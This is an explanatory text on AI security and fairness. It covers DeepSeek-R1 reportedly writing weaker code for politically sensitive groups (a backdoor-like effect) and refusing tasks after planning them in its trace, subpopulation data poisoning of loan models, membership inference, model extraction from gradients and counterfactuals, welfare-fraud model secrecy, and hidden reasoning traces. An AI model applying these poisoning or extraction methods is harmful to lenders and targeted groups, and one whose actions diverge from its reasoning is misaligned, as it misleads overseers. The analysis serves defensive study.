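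### Weaker code for politically sensitive groups

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the language model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the model wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. CrowdStrike sells cybersecurity products, so independent confirmation would be particularly valuable.

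The company gave the model 50 programming tasks. It combined each with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as a financial institution based in Taiwan, and ran every combination five times, producing 30,250 answers. The descriptions were irrelevant to the code. A second language model graded the answers for security. When the prompt had no trigger words, 19% of the answers had vulnerabilities. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% of the answers had severe vulnerabilities.

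CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but a rise from 19% to 27.2% is an increase of 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. The Tibet figure comes from 250 answers, of which 68 were vulnerable. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers, the difference is just over twice its standard error. Among 120 comparisons with the baseline, chance alone would probably produce one or two differences that large. The wider pattern is more convincing than this one figure, because CrowdStrike found statistically significant increases for several terms that anyone would have suspected in advance, including Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet.

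The grader, which agreed with a human on 91% of 85 sample answers, is another source of doubt. Its mistakes would make the difference look smaller than it is if they were equally common with and without the trigger words, but mistakes caused by the trigger words could create a difference where none exists.

In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked the model for a complete web application for a Uyghur community. The model produced a working site with a password page, but anyone could open the administrator's panel without logging in. The website it built for a football fan club had milder flaws. The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the work in detail in its reasoning trace. This is another reason not to rely on a trace to predict what a model will do.

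There is little independent evidence on CrowdStrike's finding. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups*, an incident record from September 2025, describes nearly twice as many flaws for certain groups, but it summarises CrowdStrike's own earlier research. On the discussion forum LessWrong, gersonkroiz's *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* reports a failure to replicate the result and warns that the method might be to blame. A commenter who examined the data concluded that the model wrote insecure code about 85% of the time even without trigger words, and perhaps slightly more often with them. CrowdStrike's baseline was 19%, so the two tests can hardly have measured the same thing, and a baseline of 85% leaves little room for an increase. The finding therefore remains plausible but unconfirmed, and DeepSeek has since released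 newer models.

If the effect is real, it is a security weakness as well as a bias, because the affected groups get less secure code. Someone who wanted to break into Tibetan organisations could expect to find more flaws in their software. The effect resembles a backdoor that victims trigger by describing themselves honestly. CrowdStrike does not think DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training for political conformity may have led the model to associate these groups with negative traits, but says it lacks the information to be sure.

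### Groups whose records are easier to find

Small groups may also be more exposed to membership inference because, as explained earlier, a model can memorise their few records. A simple version of the attack shows how large the difference could be. Suppose the attacker knows a person's details and whether they repaid a loan. The attacker checks whether the bank's model predicts that outcome correctly and, if it does, guesses that the person's record was in the training data. The attacker then correctly identifies a share of the training records equal to the model's accuracy on its training data, and wrongly accuses a share of outsiders equal to its accuracy on new data. The attacker's advantage is

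accuracy on training records − accuracy on new records

Suppose the model is right about 86% of the training records and 84% of the new records from a large group. That gives the attacker an advantage of only two percentage points, so they learn almost nothing. For a small group whose records the model has memorised, it might be right about 97% of the training records but only 77% of the new ones, an advantage of 20 points. With equal numbers of members and outsiders, the attacker would guess correctly 51% of the time in the large group and 60% in the small one.

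If the small group makes up 2% of the records, the average advantage is 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 20, or about 2.4 points. The bank might cite this average in its assurance case as evidence that the attack fails. That would be true for most customers but false for the small group, against whom the attack has a 20-point advantage.

These figures are invented, and more careful attacks use the model's confidence as well as its decision. A bank can measure the gap between training and new records for each group without simulating an attacker. Still, the people at risk may not belong to any legally recognised group. An unusually large loan or an odd career can make someone from the majority just as easy to pick out, so checks by ethnicity or sex would miss some of the most exposed people. Defences against this attack can also widen gaps in accuracy between groups, which complicates the choice of remedy.

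### Poisoning aimed at one group

In the cases so far, the attacker exploits existing unequal treatment, but an attacker can also create it. Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, designed training examples to widen the difference in a model's treatment of two groups. They found that the attack could work even without access to the target model, by using a substitute model to prepare the examples. Jagielski and colleagues (2021), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, targeted narrower groups. Their attacker selects similar people, either by chosen features or with software that groups similar records, and adds mislabelled examples resembling them to the training data. The model then does badly on those people and about as well as before on everyone else.

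Such an attack can do severe damage without showing up in average accuracy. Suppose the bank has 100,000 past loans, of which 1,000 went to residents of one town, and 800 of those residents repaid. The model learns a repayment rate of 80% for the town, and the bank approves anyone whose predicted rate is at least 60%. A dishonest data supplier then adds records of 500 invented residents who defaulted. The town's apparent repayment rate falls to 800 in 1,500, or 53%, and the bank rejects every applicant from the town.

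The false records make up 0.5% of the data. The model's accuracy on genuine applications from the town falls from 80% to 20%, but because the town supplies 1% of applicants, overall accuracy drops by only 0.6 percentage points. On a test set of 10,000 applications with accuracy around 85%, a change of that size could easily be chance. A separate check on the town's 100 test records would show correct decisions falling from about 80 to about 20.

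Even the separate check becomes less reliable if the bank draws its test records from the contaminated pool. One in three of the town's test records would then be an invented default, and the model's refusal of each would count as correct. The town's score would be 47% instead of 20%, and the analyst might conclude that residents are merely hard to predict. Test data should therefore come from a source that the supplier of the training data can't alter.

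A rival lender might want such an attack in order to pick up the 800 good borrowers in every thousand. Somebody with a grudge might want to harm the town or expose the bank to a discrimination claim. A fraudster could reverse the method, inventing borrowers who always repay to win approval for a particular type of applicant. Each version violates the integrity of the training data, so it belongs in a security assessment even if the first sign is a complaint about unfairness.

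Genuine lending records that were biased could have had the same effect on the model, but the bank could correct or reweight those. After an attack, the bank also has to find out how the false records got in, or the supplier can add more before the next retraining.

### Unfairness that gives an attacker nothing

The hiring model trained on data from a period when employers hired far more men than women may give women lower scores than equally qualified men. Men benefit from this fault only by applying for a job in the normal way, so the employer's threat model could include every plausible attacker and still not cover it.

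A hiring model that favours men also has a security weakness if it relies on a shortcut that applicants can fake, such as membership of certain sports clubs. Unqualified applicants of either sex could invent a membership to raise their scores, which is an integrity problem. Checking memberships would solve that problem but not the discrimination, because the genuine members would still be mostly men.

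The discrimination is wrong even if no attacker exploits it, because it denies women a fair chance at work they could do, usually without their knowing it. Many legal systems prohibit it whether or not the employer intended it. A single prejudiced manager affects one team's applicants, but a model that many employers buy can reject the same woman at all of them. Innocent people whom a police search wrongly lists as possible suspects are likewise harmed even if no criminal ever learns about the error rates.

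## Does keeping a system's workings secret make it safer?

If the bank published the false match rates of its face check, customers in group B would learn that their accounts were less safe, and impostors would learn whom to target. Organisations often give the risk of helping attackers as a reason for not disclosing how an AI system works. They also keep secrets for commercial reasons, which later sections cover. Security engineers argued about this kind of secrecy long before machine learning, and most came to distrust it.

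### Kerckhoffs' principle

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs published rules for military ciphers. One, now called Kerckhoffs' principle, was that a cipher system must not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put it more bluntly: "The enemy knows the system being used."

The users then have to protect only the key, a short secret that they can change whenever they like. An army that relied on a secret design instead would have to replace every cipher machine after a leak, and might not discover the leak until too late.

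Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding a design helps, because attackers first have to work out what they are attacking. They object to secrecy as the main protection because it can give the owner a false sense of security and keeps away outsiders who might have found the flaws.

Suppose that an attacker knows the design with probability s, and that an attacker who knows it can break in with probability b. If nobody can break in without knowing the design, the chance of a successful attack is

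s × b

If the design is sound, b might be only 1%, so secrecy just reduces an already small risk. A weak design might have a b of 100%, which makes the risk depend entirely on s, and s tends to grow over time. If there is a 10% chance each year that an employee, supplier or thief leaks the design, the chance of a leak within ten years is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

### What carries over to AI

Hall and colleagues draw three lessons for AI from this history. They argue from experience and do not measure whether open systems suffer fewer attacks than closed ones.

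The first lesson is to state what a system does not guarantee. A good threat model lists the attacks the designer did not try to stop, so buyers know where not to use the product. Hall and colleagues find that AI researchers have made more progress in defining what their systems guarantee than in defining what they don't. The bank, for example, could warn that it never tested its loan model for records planted by a data supplier.

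Another lesson is to invite outside scrutiny. NIST chooses new encryption methods through public competitions, where anyone may attack the proposed designs. Many companies pay rewards for reports of flaws. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the developer privately and publishes after the developer has had time to fix the flaw. Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's caveat that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix what they find. In AI, terms of service often discourage this research, and some researchers have had to redact their findings.

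A case study of anonymised data supports both sides. Experts had long doubted that removing names was enough to protect people, but organisations kept publishing "anonymised" records, including Netflix viewing histories, until researchers identified individuals in them. These public demonstrations changed how organisations behaved, but nobody could withdraw the data already released, which is a good reason to be careful before publishing anything irreversibly.

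Scrutiny by specialists also helps people who couldn't do it themselves. Few shoppers can assess the encryption on a payment page, and few benefit claimants could assess a fraud model, even though they can't opt out of it.

The comparison with older security problems has limits. A software company can publish its code without exposing its customers' data. An AI model's behaviour comes from its training data, so publishing the untrained design reveals little about how it behaves, while publishing the data or the trained parameters may expose the people in the records. Hall and colleagues also point to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Publishing what an AI system measures may therefore make the system less useful, and they know of no good equivalent of this problem in security research.

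### A model has no replaceable key

Like a key, a model's parameters are a list of numbers that the owner may want to hide. OWASP warns that attackers who obtain them can use them to prepare malicious inputs. But the bank can't replace them with fresh random numbers, as it could a key, because they hold everything the model has learned. It can retrain the model, but the same data and method will probably produce the same shortcuts. Hiding the parameters also doesn't stop every attack, because attackers can prepare some attacks on a substitute model, as with the poisoning in the previous section.

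Disclosed weaknesses are also harder to fix in AI systems than in ordinary software. A programmer can usually find the lines that cause a reported bug, change them and send out an update, but a weakness in a trained model can rarely be traced to specific parameters. The developers of the Heartbleed detector described earlier could add the missed attacks to the training data, but retraining might change the detector's answers to other traffic, and a new variation might still get past it. If the developers had released the parameters, anyone who had downloaded them could keep using the old version.

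Hall and colleagues report that the researcher Sam Marks has, for this reason, asked whether AI is more like biosecurity than cybersecurity. Nobody can quickly patch human bodies against a newly published pathogen. Coordinated disclosure assumes that a few months' delay is long enough for a repair, which may not be true for a model. It may also be unclear whom to tell. If a model reveals memorised records, the finder could contact the developer, the owner of the data or the people it describes, and their interests may conflict.

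Keeping quiet about a weakness leaves it in place for the next person who finds it. Until it is fixed, the operator can block known attacks, limit what the model is allowed to do, or have staff review its decisions. OWASP recommends such external controls for high-risk uses in any case, because behaviour trained into a model is not fully reliable.

### OWASP's advice to be both discreet and open

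OWASP's guide has one control for limiting technical details and another for transparency, and the two refer to each other. Under the first, organisations should treat technical details as an asset to protect, consider the risk before publishing articles about a system, and keep such details out of the model's output. Under the second, they should inform users about roughly how the model works, its training, the type and source of its data, its expected accuracy and robustness, and any remaining security risks.

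OWASP recommends being transparent while minimising the information that helps attackers, but it leaves readers to decide the hard cases. Other cases are easy. OWASP suggests warning users that an AI agent could be manipulated if it reads untrusted data, and advising them to give it as few permissions as possible. Attackers already know about this kind of manipulation, so the warning mainly helps users. However, an attacker who learns the software version on the bank's server can look up its known flaws, and a loan applicant has no use for that information.

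The bank's false match rates by group are a hard case because both sides can use them. One option is to give the rates to the buyer, the auditor and the regulator immediately, and to the public after the bank has reduced the gap between groups.

OWASP also sees an advantage in choosing technology that attackers know less well. This is close to the kind of secrecy Kerckhoffs warned against. Unfamiliar technology may slow an attacker down, but fewer friendly experts will have examined it.

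### The Dutch welfare-fraud system

The argument that disclosure lets people game a system is most common in fraud detection, where the people being checked can change the data the system uses. The Dutch government used this argument to defend SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), which combined records from several public bodies to find people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. The law allowed SyRI to use 17 categories of data, including housing, debts and health insurance.

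The government told the Hague District Court (2020) that the system gave points for each risk indicator, with more points for rarer ones, and flagged anyone whose total reached a fixed cut-off. Analysts then reviewed the flagged cases. The government refused to disclose the model or its full list of indicators because citizens could then adjust their conduct.

It had already revealed a few indicators as examples, and some would be easier for a fraudster to get round than others. According to AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned*, one was low water use, which might mean that a claimant lives with somebody else. A fraudster who knew this could leave a tap running. An innocent person who has a broken meter or collects rainwater would need to know about the indicator to explain the low reading.

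Another example of an indicator was a person claiming both social assistance as a single householder and a healthcare allowance for married couples. The way to avoid this flag is to stop making contradictory claims, so publishing the indicator would deter fraud or lead people to correct honest mistakes.

The court accepted that welfare fraud was a serious problem and that the state could use new technology against it. But it ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life. The judges could not check the government's claim that SyRI was only a simple decision tree, and they doubted that people could defend themselves against a risk report. The government had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and the court saw a risk of bias based on low income or an immigrant background. Without knowing how the model worked, nobody could tell whether the safeguards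 dealt with that risk.

Human Rights Watch (2020) concluded that the government had failed to persuade the court that it needed to keep the model secret. But the court did not insist on disclosure. It required either insight into the indicators and the model or further legal safeguards to make up for the lack of it. By that reasoning, a government might be allowed to keep some details from the public if someone independent could check them.

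### The British fairness analysis

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine learning model to assess requests for advances, which are early payments to people claiming a benefit called Universal Credit. The model refers high-risk requests to an employee, who decides whether to pay.

The department has long argued that openness would help criminals. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*, a minister refused to publish even trial results, saying that fraudsters could use them. ICO's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2024) records that the information regulator accepted this type of argument in July 2024, deciding that the department could withhold the remaining details of its anti-fraud models to protect the prevention or detection of crime.

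In February 2024, an internal analysis by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) found that its AI fraud detection model treated people differently by age, disability, marital status and nationality, and that the differences were statistically significant. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained a copy, and *Revealed* (Booth, 2024) reported the findings in the Guardian that December. But according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, the department had blacked out which groups fared worse, which officials said was to stop people gaming the system.

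Seven months later, the department published this kind of detail itself. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee had criticised it for not doing enough to understand the model's effects. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports that the department promised in response to publish its bias analysis. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares groups over the year to March 2025. It counts a referral as correct if the employee then refused the payment.

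| Group | Compared with | Relative likelihood of referral | Relative likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The department concluded that there was minimal concern about unfair treatment, but decided to retrain the model to reduce the inconsistencies by age and nationality. It regarded the result for couples as good because both ratios are below 1. An outsider can now check this. Let r be the share of single claimants' requests that the model refers and c the share of those referrals that are correct. The share of requests wrongly referred is then

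single claimants: r(1 − c)

couples: 0.83r(1 − 0.24c)

The second is larger whenever c is above about 21%. If half of the single claimants' referrals were correct, the model wrongly referred couples about 1.5 times as often as single claimants. Readers can't tell whether this happened because the tables give only ratios. The department could easily find out, and the calculation doesn't require knowing how the model works.

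### Which details would help a fraudster?

A fraudster could try to use the same table. People who reported an illness were much less likely to be referred, so a dishonest claimant might invent an illness. But the ratio doesn't show that the model uses the answer, because people who report an illness may differ from others in many ways.

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, examined classified material during a visit to the department and was satisfied that the model does not use nationality, or anything similar, as a risk factor (IMA, 2026). If that was already true in 2024–25, the model referred non-UK nationals more often because of other features, and a fraudster would have gained nothing by lying about nationality.

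The gaming argument is stronger for age. A criminal with a stock of stolen identities could use those of people aged 35 to 44 instead of 16 to 24. On the published averages, this would cut the chance of referral by 40%. The advantage may not last once the department retrains the model.

However, organised criminals can also learn by experiment. The department reports a median delay of one day for requests that the model flagged and an employee approved, and no delay for requests that no fraud control flagged. Someone who makes hundreds of requests could look for patterns in the delays, although other fraud checks cause the same delay. An honest claimant makes one request and learns almost nothing, so secrecy may hide more from honest people than from organised criminals.

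| Detail | Use to a fraudster | Use to everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Exact indicators, points and cut-off | High: shows what to fake and how much is enough | High for people wrongly flagged |
| An indicator based on contradictory claims | Low: avoiding it means dropping a claim | Lets people correct mistakes |
| Type of model and categories of data | Low | Lets experts and courts judge whether the method is suitable |
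| Referral rates by group | Some, if the fraudster can choose an identity | Reveals unequal scrutiny |
| Share of referrals that are correct, by group | Very low | Reveals who bears the cost of mistakes |
| Existence of random checks | None, and may deter | Shows that the department looks for missed fraud |

Most details people need to judge fairness are reasonably safe to publish. It is harder to decide whether to publish the exact scoring rules, because someone wrongly accused of fraud may need the same facts that a fraudster wants.

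Random checks come closest to Kerckhoffs' replaceable key. The department sends employees the high-risk requests and a random sample of the low-risk ones. Suppose it samples 5% of low-risk requests, and a fraudster who knows the model perfectly makes 20 requests that the model rates as low-risk. The chance that an employee examines at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The department can publish the method and the percentage, because the fraudster still can't predict which requests will be picked.

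## How much of a model do its explanations give away?

An organisation that keeps its scoring rules secret can still give them away through the explanations it sends to individuals. An explanation reveals more about the model than the decision alone, so someone who collects enough explanations may be able to rebuild the model. How many they need depends on the model, the type of explanation and what they already know, though one can be enough for the simplest models. The owner could then lose customers to a cheap copy, and an attacker could study the copy without sending queries that the owner might notice.

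### One explanation of a linear model

Suppose that a bank's model uses 20 features and computes

f(x) = w·x + b

Here x is the list of an applicant's features and w is a list of 20 weights. The product w·x multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results. The bank approves an applicant if f(x) is zero or more. A competitor who can submit invented applications wants to find the 20 weights and b, a total of 21 unknowns.

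If the bank returns only the score, each query gives one equation, so the competitor needs 21 well-chosen queries. The competitor could set every feature to zero, which returns b, and then set one feature at a time to 1.

If the bank returns the gradient as well, one query is enough. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) points out that the gradient of a linear model is w. The competitor then finds b by subtracting w·x from the score.

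A counterfactual can reveal nearly as much, even if the bank never discloses a score. Suppose the bank returns the nearest application, by Euclidean distance, that would have changed the decision. The shortest path to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, so the change from the application x to the counterfactual c is parallel to w. Since c lies on the boundary, w·c + b = 0, and the competitor can solve for b. The competitor can't tell whether two weights are 1 and −2 or 10 and −20, but b scales with the weights, so the decisions are the same.

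For example, a simplified version of the bank's earlier formula scores applicants by subtracting twice their debt from their income, both in thousands of pounds, and approves those who score at least 28. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10 scores 10. The nearest approved application has an income of 33.6 and a debt of 2.8. Income has risen by 3.6 and debt has fallen by 7.2, so debt must count twice as heavily as income. The cut-off must be 33.6 − 2 × 2.8 = 28.

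Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that how much a counterfactual reveals depends heavily on the choice of distance. If "nearest" means the smallest total change, the bank would tell the same applicant to cut the debt from 10 to 1 and leave income alone. The competitor then learns one point on the boundary and learns that debt counts at least as heavily as income, but not the ratio of the two weights. Otto and colleagues describe a method that needs p + 1 such counterfactuals for a model with p features.

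| What the service returns | Queries for 20 features | What the competitor recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 21 | All weights and b |
| Score and gradient | 1 | All weights and b |
| Decision and nearest counterfactual, Euclidean distance | 1 | Every decision |
| Decision and nearest counterfactual, smallest total change | 21 | Every decision |
| Decision only | More for greater precision | An approximation |

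They also studied robust counterfactuals, which include a safety margin so that the applicant would still be approved if the figures changed slightly. These double the number of queries the competitor needs, because it must also get an ordinary decision for each counterfactual.

The proofs assume that the service always finds the exact nearest point and that features can take any value. A real bank would probably round its advice. If it told the applicant to aim for an income of 34 and a debt of 3, the changes would be 4 and 7, and the competitor would think debt counted 1.75 times as much as income. That is a good estimate from one query, and more queries could improve it.

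One gradient can also be enough to recover a nonlinear model. The bank's original formula also included 0.1 × income × years in the job. For the applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 10 and two years in the job, the score was 16 and the gradient was 1.2 for income, −2 for debt and 3 for years. A competitor who guesses the general form of the formula can divide 3 by 30 to get the 0.1, then subtract 0.1 × 2 from 1.2 to get the income weight of 1. The debt weight is −2. With these weights, the terms add up to the score of 16, so the formula has no added constant.

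### Neural networks

Milli and colleagues proved a similar result for a simple neural network with two layers:

f(x) = w₁ max(A₁·x, 0) + … + w_h max(A_h·x, 0)

Each of the h terms is a hidden unit. Unit i has weights A_i and contributes nothing while A_i·x is negative. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network behaves like a linear model and its gradient stays the same. The gradient changes by w_i A_i when unit i switches on, and by −w_i A_i when it switches off.

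The attacker picks a random line through the input space and looks for these jumps. If the gradients at two points differ, at least one unit switches between them, and the attacker can repeatedly halve the interval to find where. After finding all h jumps, the attacker knows every unit's weights except their signs, which another 2h scores are enough to work out.

The number of queries grows in proportion to h log(h/δ) and does not depend on the number of features. Here δ is the chance of failure the attacker accepts. An attacker who sees only scores can estimate each gradient by changing the features one at a time, but this multiplies the number of queries by roughly the number of features.

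The theorem has three assumptions. The first two, that each A_i has length 1 and that no two are parallel, affect only how one writes the network down. The third, that no A_i is a weighted sum of the others, excludes every network with more hidden units than features. The theorem also does not cover deeper networks.

In their tests, Milli and colleagues trained copies of image classifiers to match both the outputs and the gradients of the originals. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs.

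| Original model | Queries with gradients | Queries without gradients |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer network, MNIST | 1 | 784 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 10 | 1,000 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR10 | 100 | 10,000 |

The saving was smaller for more complex models. For VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients cut the queries needed to reach 75% accuracy by a factor of about ten. The comparison also counts requests, not the amount of data returned. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so ten gradients contain thousands of numbers. Still, fewer requests help an attacker who pays for each one or wants to avoid notice.

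Processing the gradient before release may not protect the model. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many slightly altered copies of an image to make a cleaner saliency map. In these experiments, the averaged gradient was practically as useful to the attacker as the raw one.

An attack can still take millions of queries even with gradients. *Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a survey of 25 studies, describes an attack on a larger network by someone with no suitable images. The attacker needed 2.5 million queries with gradients to reach an accuracy that took 20 million without them.

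### Counterfactuals from more complicated models

An attacker who cannot solve for a model's parameters can train a copy on its answers. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) copied small neural networks that predicted income, reoffending and credit card default. They trained each copy on their queries and the counterfactuals returned, then measured fidelity, the share of test cases on which the copy and the original agree.

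Fidelity was about 90% or higher after 250 queries. After 1,000, it was about 94% for income, 93% for reoffending and 98% for default. A conventional attack on the income model, without counterfactuals, reached 81% with 8,059 queries.

A copy can have high fidelity without capturing much of the original model. If a bank approves 90% of applicants, a copy that approves everyone agrees with it 90% of the time. On the credit card data, the conventional attack reached 89% fidelity, so the counterfactuals added about ten points.

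Attackers also did worse when they knew less about the training data. Aïvodji and colleagues first assumed that the attacker had records resembling it. An attacker who instead submitted random values to the income model reached about 84% to 86% fidelity after 1,000 queries. But fidelity rose when the service returned several varied counterfactuals per query, which also give applicants a choice of how to improve.

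Training a copy on counterfactuals can put its boundary in the wrong place, because counterfactuals lie just across the original model's boundary while the original queries may be far from it. Suppose a refused applicant scores 10 and the counterfactual scores 28.1. A copy trained on only these two points would place the cut-off about halfway between them, near 19, although the true cut-off is just below 28.1.

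Wang, Qian and Miao (2022), in *DualCF*, avoid this by asking for a counterfactual of the counterfactual. The second counterfactual falls just back across the boundary, at perhaps 27.9, so the halfway point between the two is 28. On five datasets, their method worked best when the attacker could make only a few queries, and its advantage shrank as the number of queries grew.

This attack works only if the service explains approvals as well as refusals. A bank could block it by explaining only refusals. This would inconvenience few people, though some approved borrowers might like to know how close they came to being refused.

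An attacker can recover a decision tree exactly from its counterfactual explanations. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna et al., 2025) describes an attack that asks for the nearest counterfactual within a chosen range of inputs. If there is none, every input in the range has the same outcome. If there is one, the attacker splits the range at that point and repeats the process on each part.

Suppose a decision tree approves applicants with an income of at least 35 and a debt of at most 12. The first counterfactual, requested for a refused applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10, reveals the split at 35. A second request shows that no applicant with an income below 35 is approved. A third, for an approved applicant with an income above 35, reveals the debt limit of 12. Two more confirm that there are no further splits, so five requests recover the whole tree.

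Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CUTPURSE*, object that real services rarely let users confine a counterfactual to a chosen range. All these attacks also assume that the attacker can submit invented inputs and get immediate answers. This is realistic for a paid online service, but less so for a bank that explains decisions only to identified applicants, perhaps after a credit check.

### Where SHAP and LIME add little

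For a linear model, exact SHAP values are as revealing as a gradient. The share of feature i is

w_i × (x_i − r_i)

where r_i is its value in the reference record. In the earlier example, debt received a share of −10 because the applicant owed 5 more than the reference, so its weight was −2. An attacker who doesn't know the reference can compare the SHAP shares of two applications that differ in every feature, because r_i cancels out when one share is subtracted from the other.

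Some attacks on more complicated models use only the ranking of features. One of these, AUTOLYCUS, changes the features that SHAP or LIME ranks as most important for a record and sends the result as a new query. It can copy simple models quite well, but that doesn't show that the explanations made it work. Magara and colleagues tested this by replacing the top-ranked features with randomly chosen ones and keeping the rest of the attack the same.

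The experiments used six datasets and five types of model. On average, the SHAP ranking lowered fidelity by 0.16 percentage points compared with a random choice, and the LIME ranking lowered it by 0.64. Neither result differs clearly from zero. Individual cases ranged from a loss of 15 points to a gain of almost 10. There was no rule for predicting which models benefit.

By default, LIME also divides each numerical feature into four ranges and reports which range the record falls into, such as "income between 22 and 31". AUTOLYCUS uses the ends of these ranges as values to try next, which raised fidelity by 6.7 points on average and by as much as 41 in one case.

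However, LIME sets the ends of the ranges by dividing its background data into four equal groups, so they don't depend on the model. Magara and colleagues found that an attacker could calculate similar ranges from their own records and do about as well. In some tests, one record per class was enough. The service's ranges were clearly better only when the attacker had no records from most classes, and then by about five points.

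They then built an attack that uses no explanations. On datasets with numerical features, its fidelity was about seven points higher than AUTOLYCUS achieved with full access to LIME. It did slightly worse on datasets with only categorical features, such as job type. The results cover simple models, default settings and attackers who can see the model's probabilities, so they don't show that SHAP and LIME are safe in general.

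The right way to measure how much an explanation gives away is to compare an attacker who has it with the same attacker without it, as Oksuz and colleagues recommend. They note that many studies introduce a better attack and an explanation at the same time, which makes it impossible to tell how much each contributed. In a study that separated the two more cleanly, training a copy of the model to match explanations as well as predictions raised accuracy by 1.25 to 9.25 points, depending on the images.

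### What explanations reveal about people

Explanations can also help an attacker tell whether a record was in the training data (membership inference), because a model's gradients or the distance to the nearest counterfactual may differ between training records and new ones. Oksuz and colleagues report that these attacks vary a lot in strength. In one test on home credit data, an attack based on counterfactual distance identified 5.13% of the training records while wrongly flagging 1% of the records that were not in the training data. In several other tests, the same type of attack did little better than guessing.

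A more direct risk is to the person who receives the explanation. Suppose someone finds a letter that lists an applicant's SHAP shares but none of the applicant's details. If they know that the weight of debt is −2 and its reference value is 5, they can work out from a share of −10 that the applicant owes 10. Protecting the training data does not prevent this, because the applicant's record need not be in it.

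Researchers have demonstrated a version of this attack on explanation services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The attackers sent their own records to learn how features relate to SHAP values and then worked backwards from another person's explanation. An organisation should therefore store and send explanations as carefully as the personal data behind them.

### What defences cost the honest user

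A model's owner can defend against copying by making explanations less precise, adding random noise to them, limiting the number of queries or trying to detect copies afterwards. An honest applicant needs one correct explanation of their own case, while an attacker copying the model needs many explanations but can tolerate errors in each.

This makes noise an unattractive defence for counterfactuals. Suppose the bank tells an applicant to reach an income of 38 when the true requirement is 40. The applicant may spend a year getting there and be refused again. An attacker who collects 100 answers with independent errors can reduce the typical error to a tenth by averaging them.

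The evidence on noise is mixed. Oksuz and colleagues describe one method of altering image explanations that changed the stolen copy's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points. In another study, hiding parts of explanations, capping large values or adding noise reduced membership leakage by 46.5% to 95%, with an average loss of usefulness of at most 3.3%. The study did not test whether the same changes prevent extraction. When counterfactuals were generated with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the output, one extraction attack performed nearly the same as it did without counterfactuals, but the counterfactuals became somewhat less useful.

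Coarser explanations can offer a better trade-off between informing people and protecting the model. A bank could list the three main reasons for a refusal in order, without numbers. In the tests by Magara and colleagues, such rankings gave attackers no advantage on average. The applicant learns what to work on but not how much they need to change. If they need a target, a counterfactual that changes one feature is easy to follow and, for a linear model, reveals much less than the counterfactual nearest in Euclidean distance.

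Query limits barely affect ordinary applicants, since few need more than a handful of explanations. But an attacker could stay under a limit by spreading 250 queries over 50 accounts, five from each. Aïvodji and colleagues add that their attack is hard to spot because it needs few queries and doesn't adapt them to the answers. A strict limit is most likely to hinder journalists and researchers, who need many queries to test for bias.

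*Watermarking Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) proposes adding a hidden mark to the counterfactuals instead of making them less accurate. The owner could then check a suspected copy of the model for signs of the mark. Users still get good explanations, but a watermark deters only attackers who offer the copy to others, because the owner can't inspect a copy that a competitor uses internally.

| Defence | Cost to an honest applicant | Main weakness |
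|---|---|---|
| Noise | May give wrong advice | Attackers can average many answers |
| Ranked reasons without numbers | No target to aim for | Does not stop attacks that need only predictions |
| One-feature counterfactuals | Fewer options | More queries still recover a linear model |
| Explaining refusals only | Little | Blocks only some attacks |
| Query limits | Almost none | Attackers can use many accounts |
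| Watermarks | Little | Cannot detect private use |

### Why language model developers hide reasoning traces

The mathematics above doesn't apply to large language models. Nobody could work out billions of parameters from a few hundred answers. Oksuz and colleagues also found little mature research on attacks that use explanations of text. The practical worry is distillation, which can give a competitor's model similar abilities without recovering the original parameters.

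A reasoning trace is useful for training another model because it shows the steps as well as the result. If a model answers a mathematics problem with "42", the other model can learn only that answer. If it also writes 2,000 words of working, the other model can train on predicting every word, and so learn how to break the problem into parts and notice a mistake. As with gradients, each request provides far more to learn from.

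OpenAI kept the full traces of its first reasoning model, o1, from users in 2024 and gave them summaries instead, citing competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Developers also withhold traces because the raw text may contain material they would not allow in an answer, and because letting customers read every trace would tempt them to train the model to write presentable ones, which might be less useful for spotting bad behaviour.

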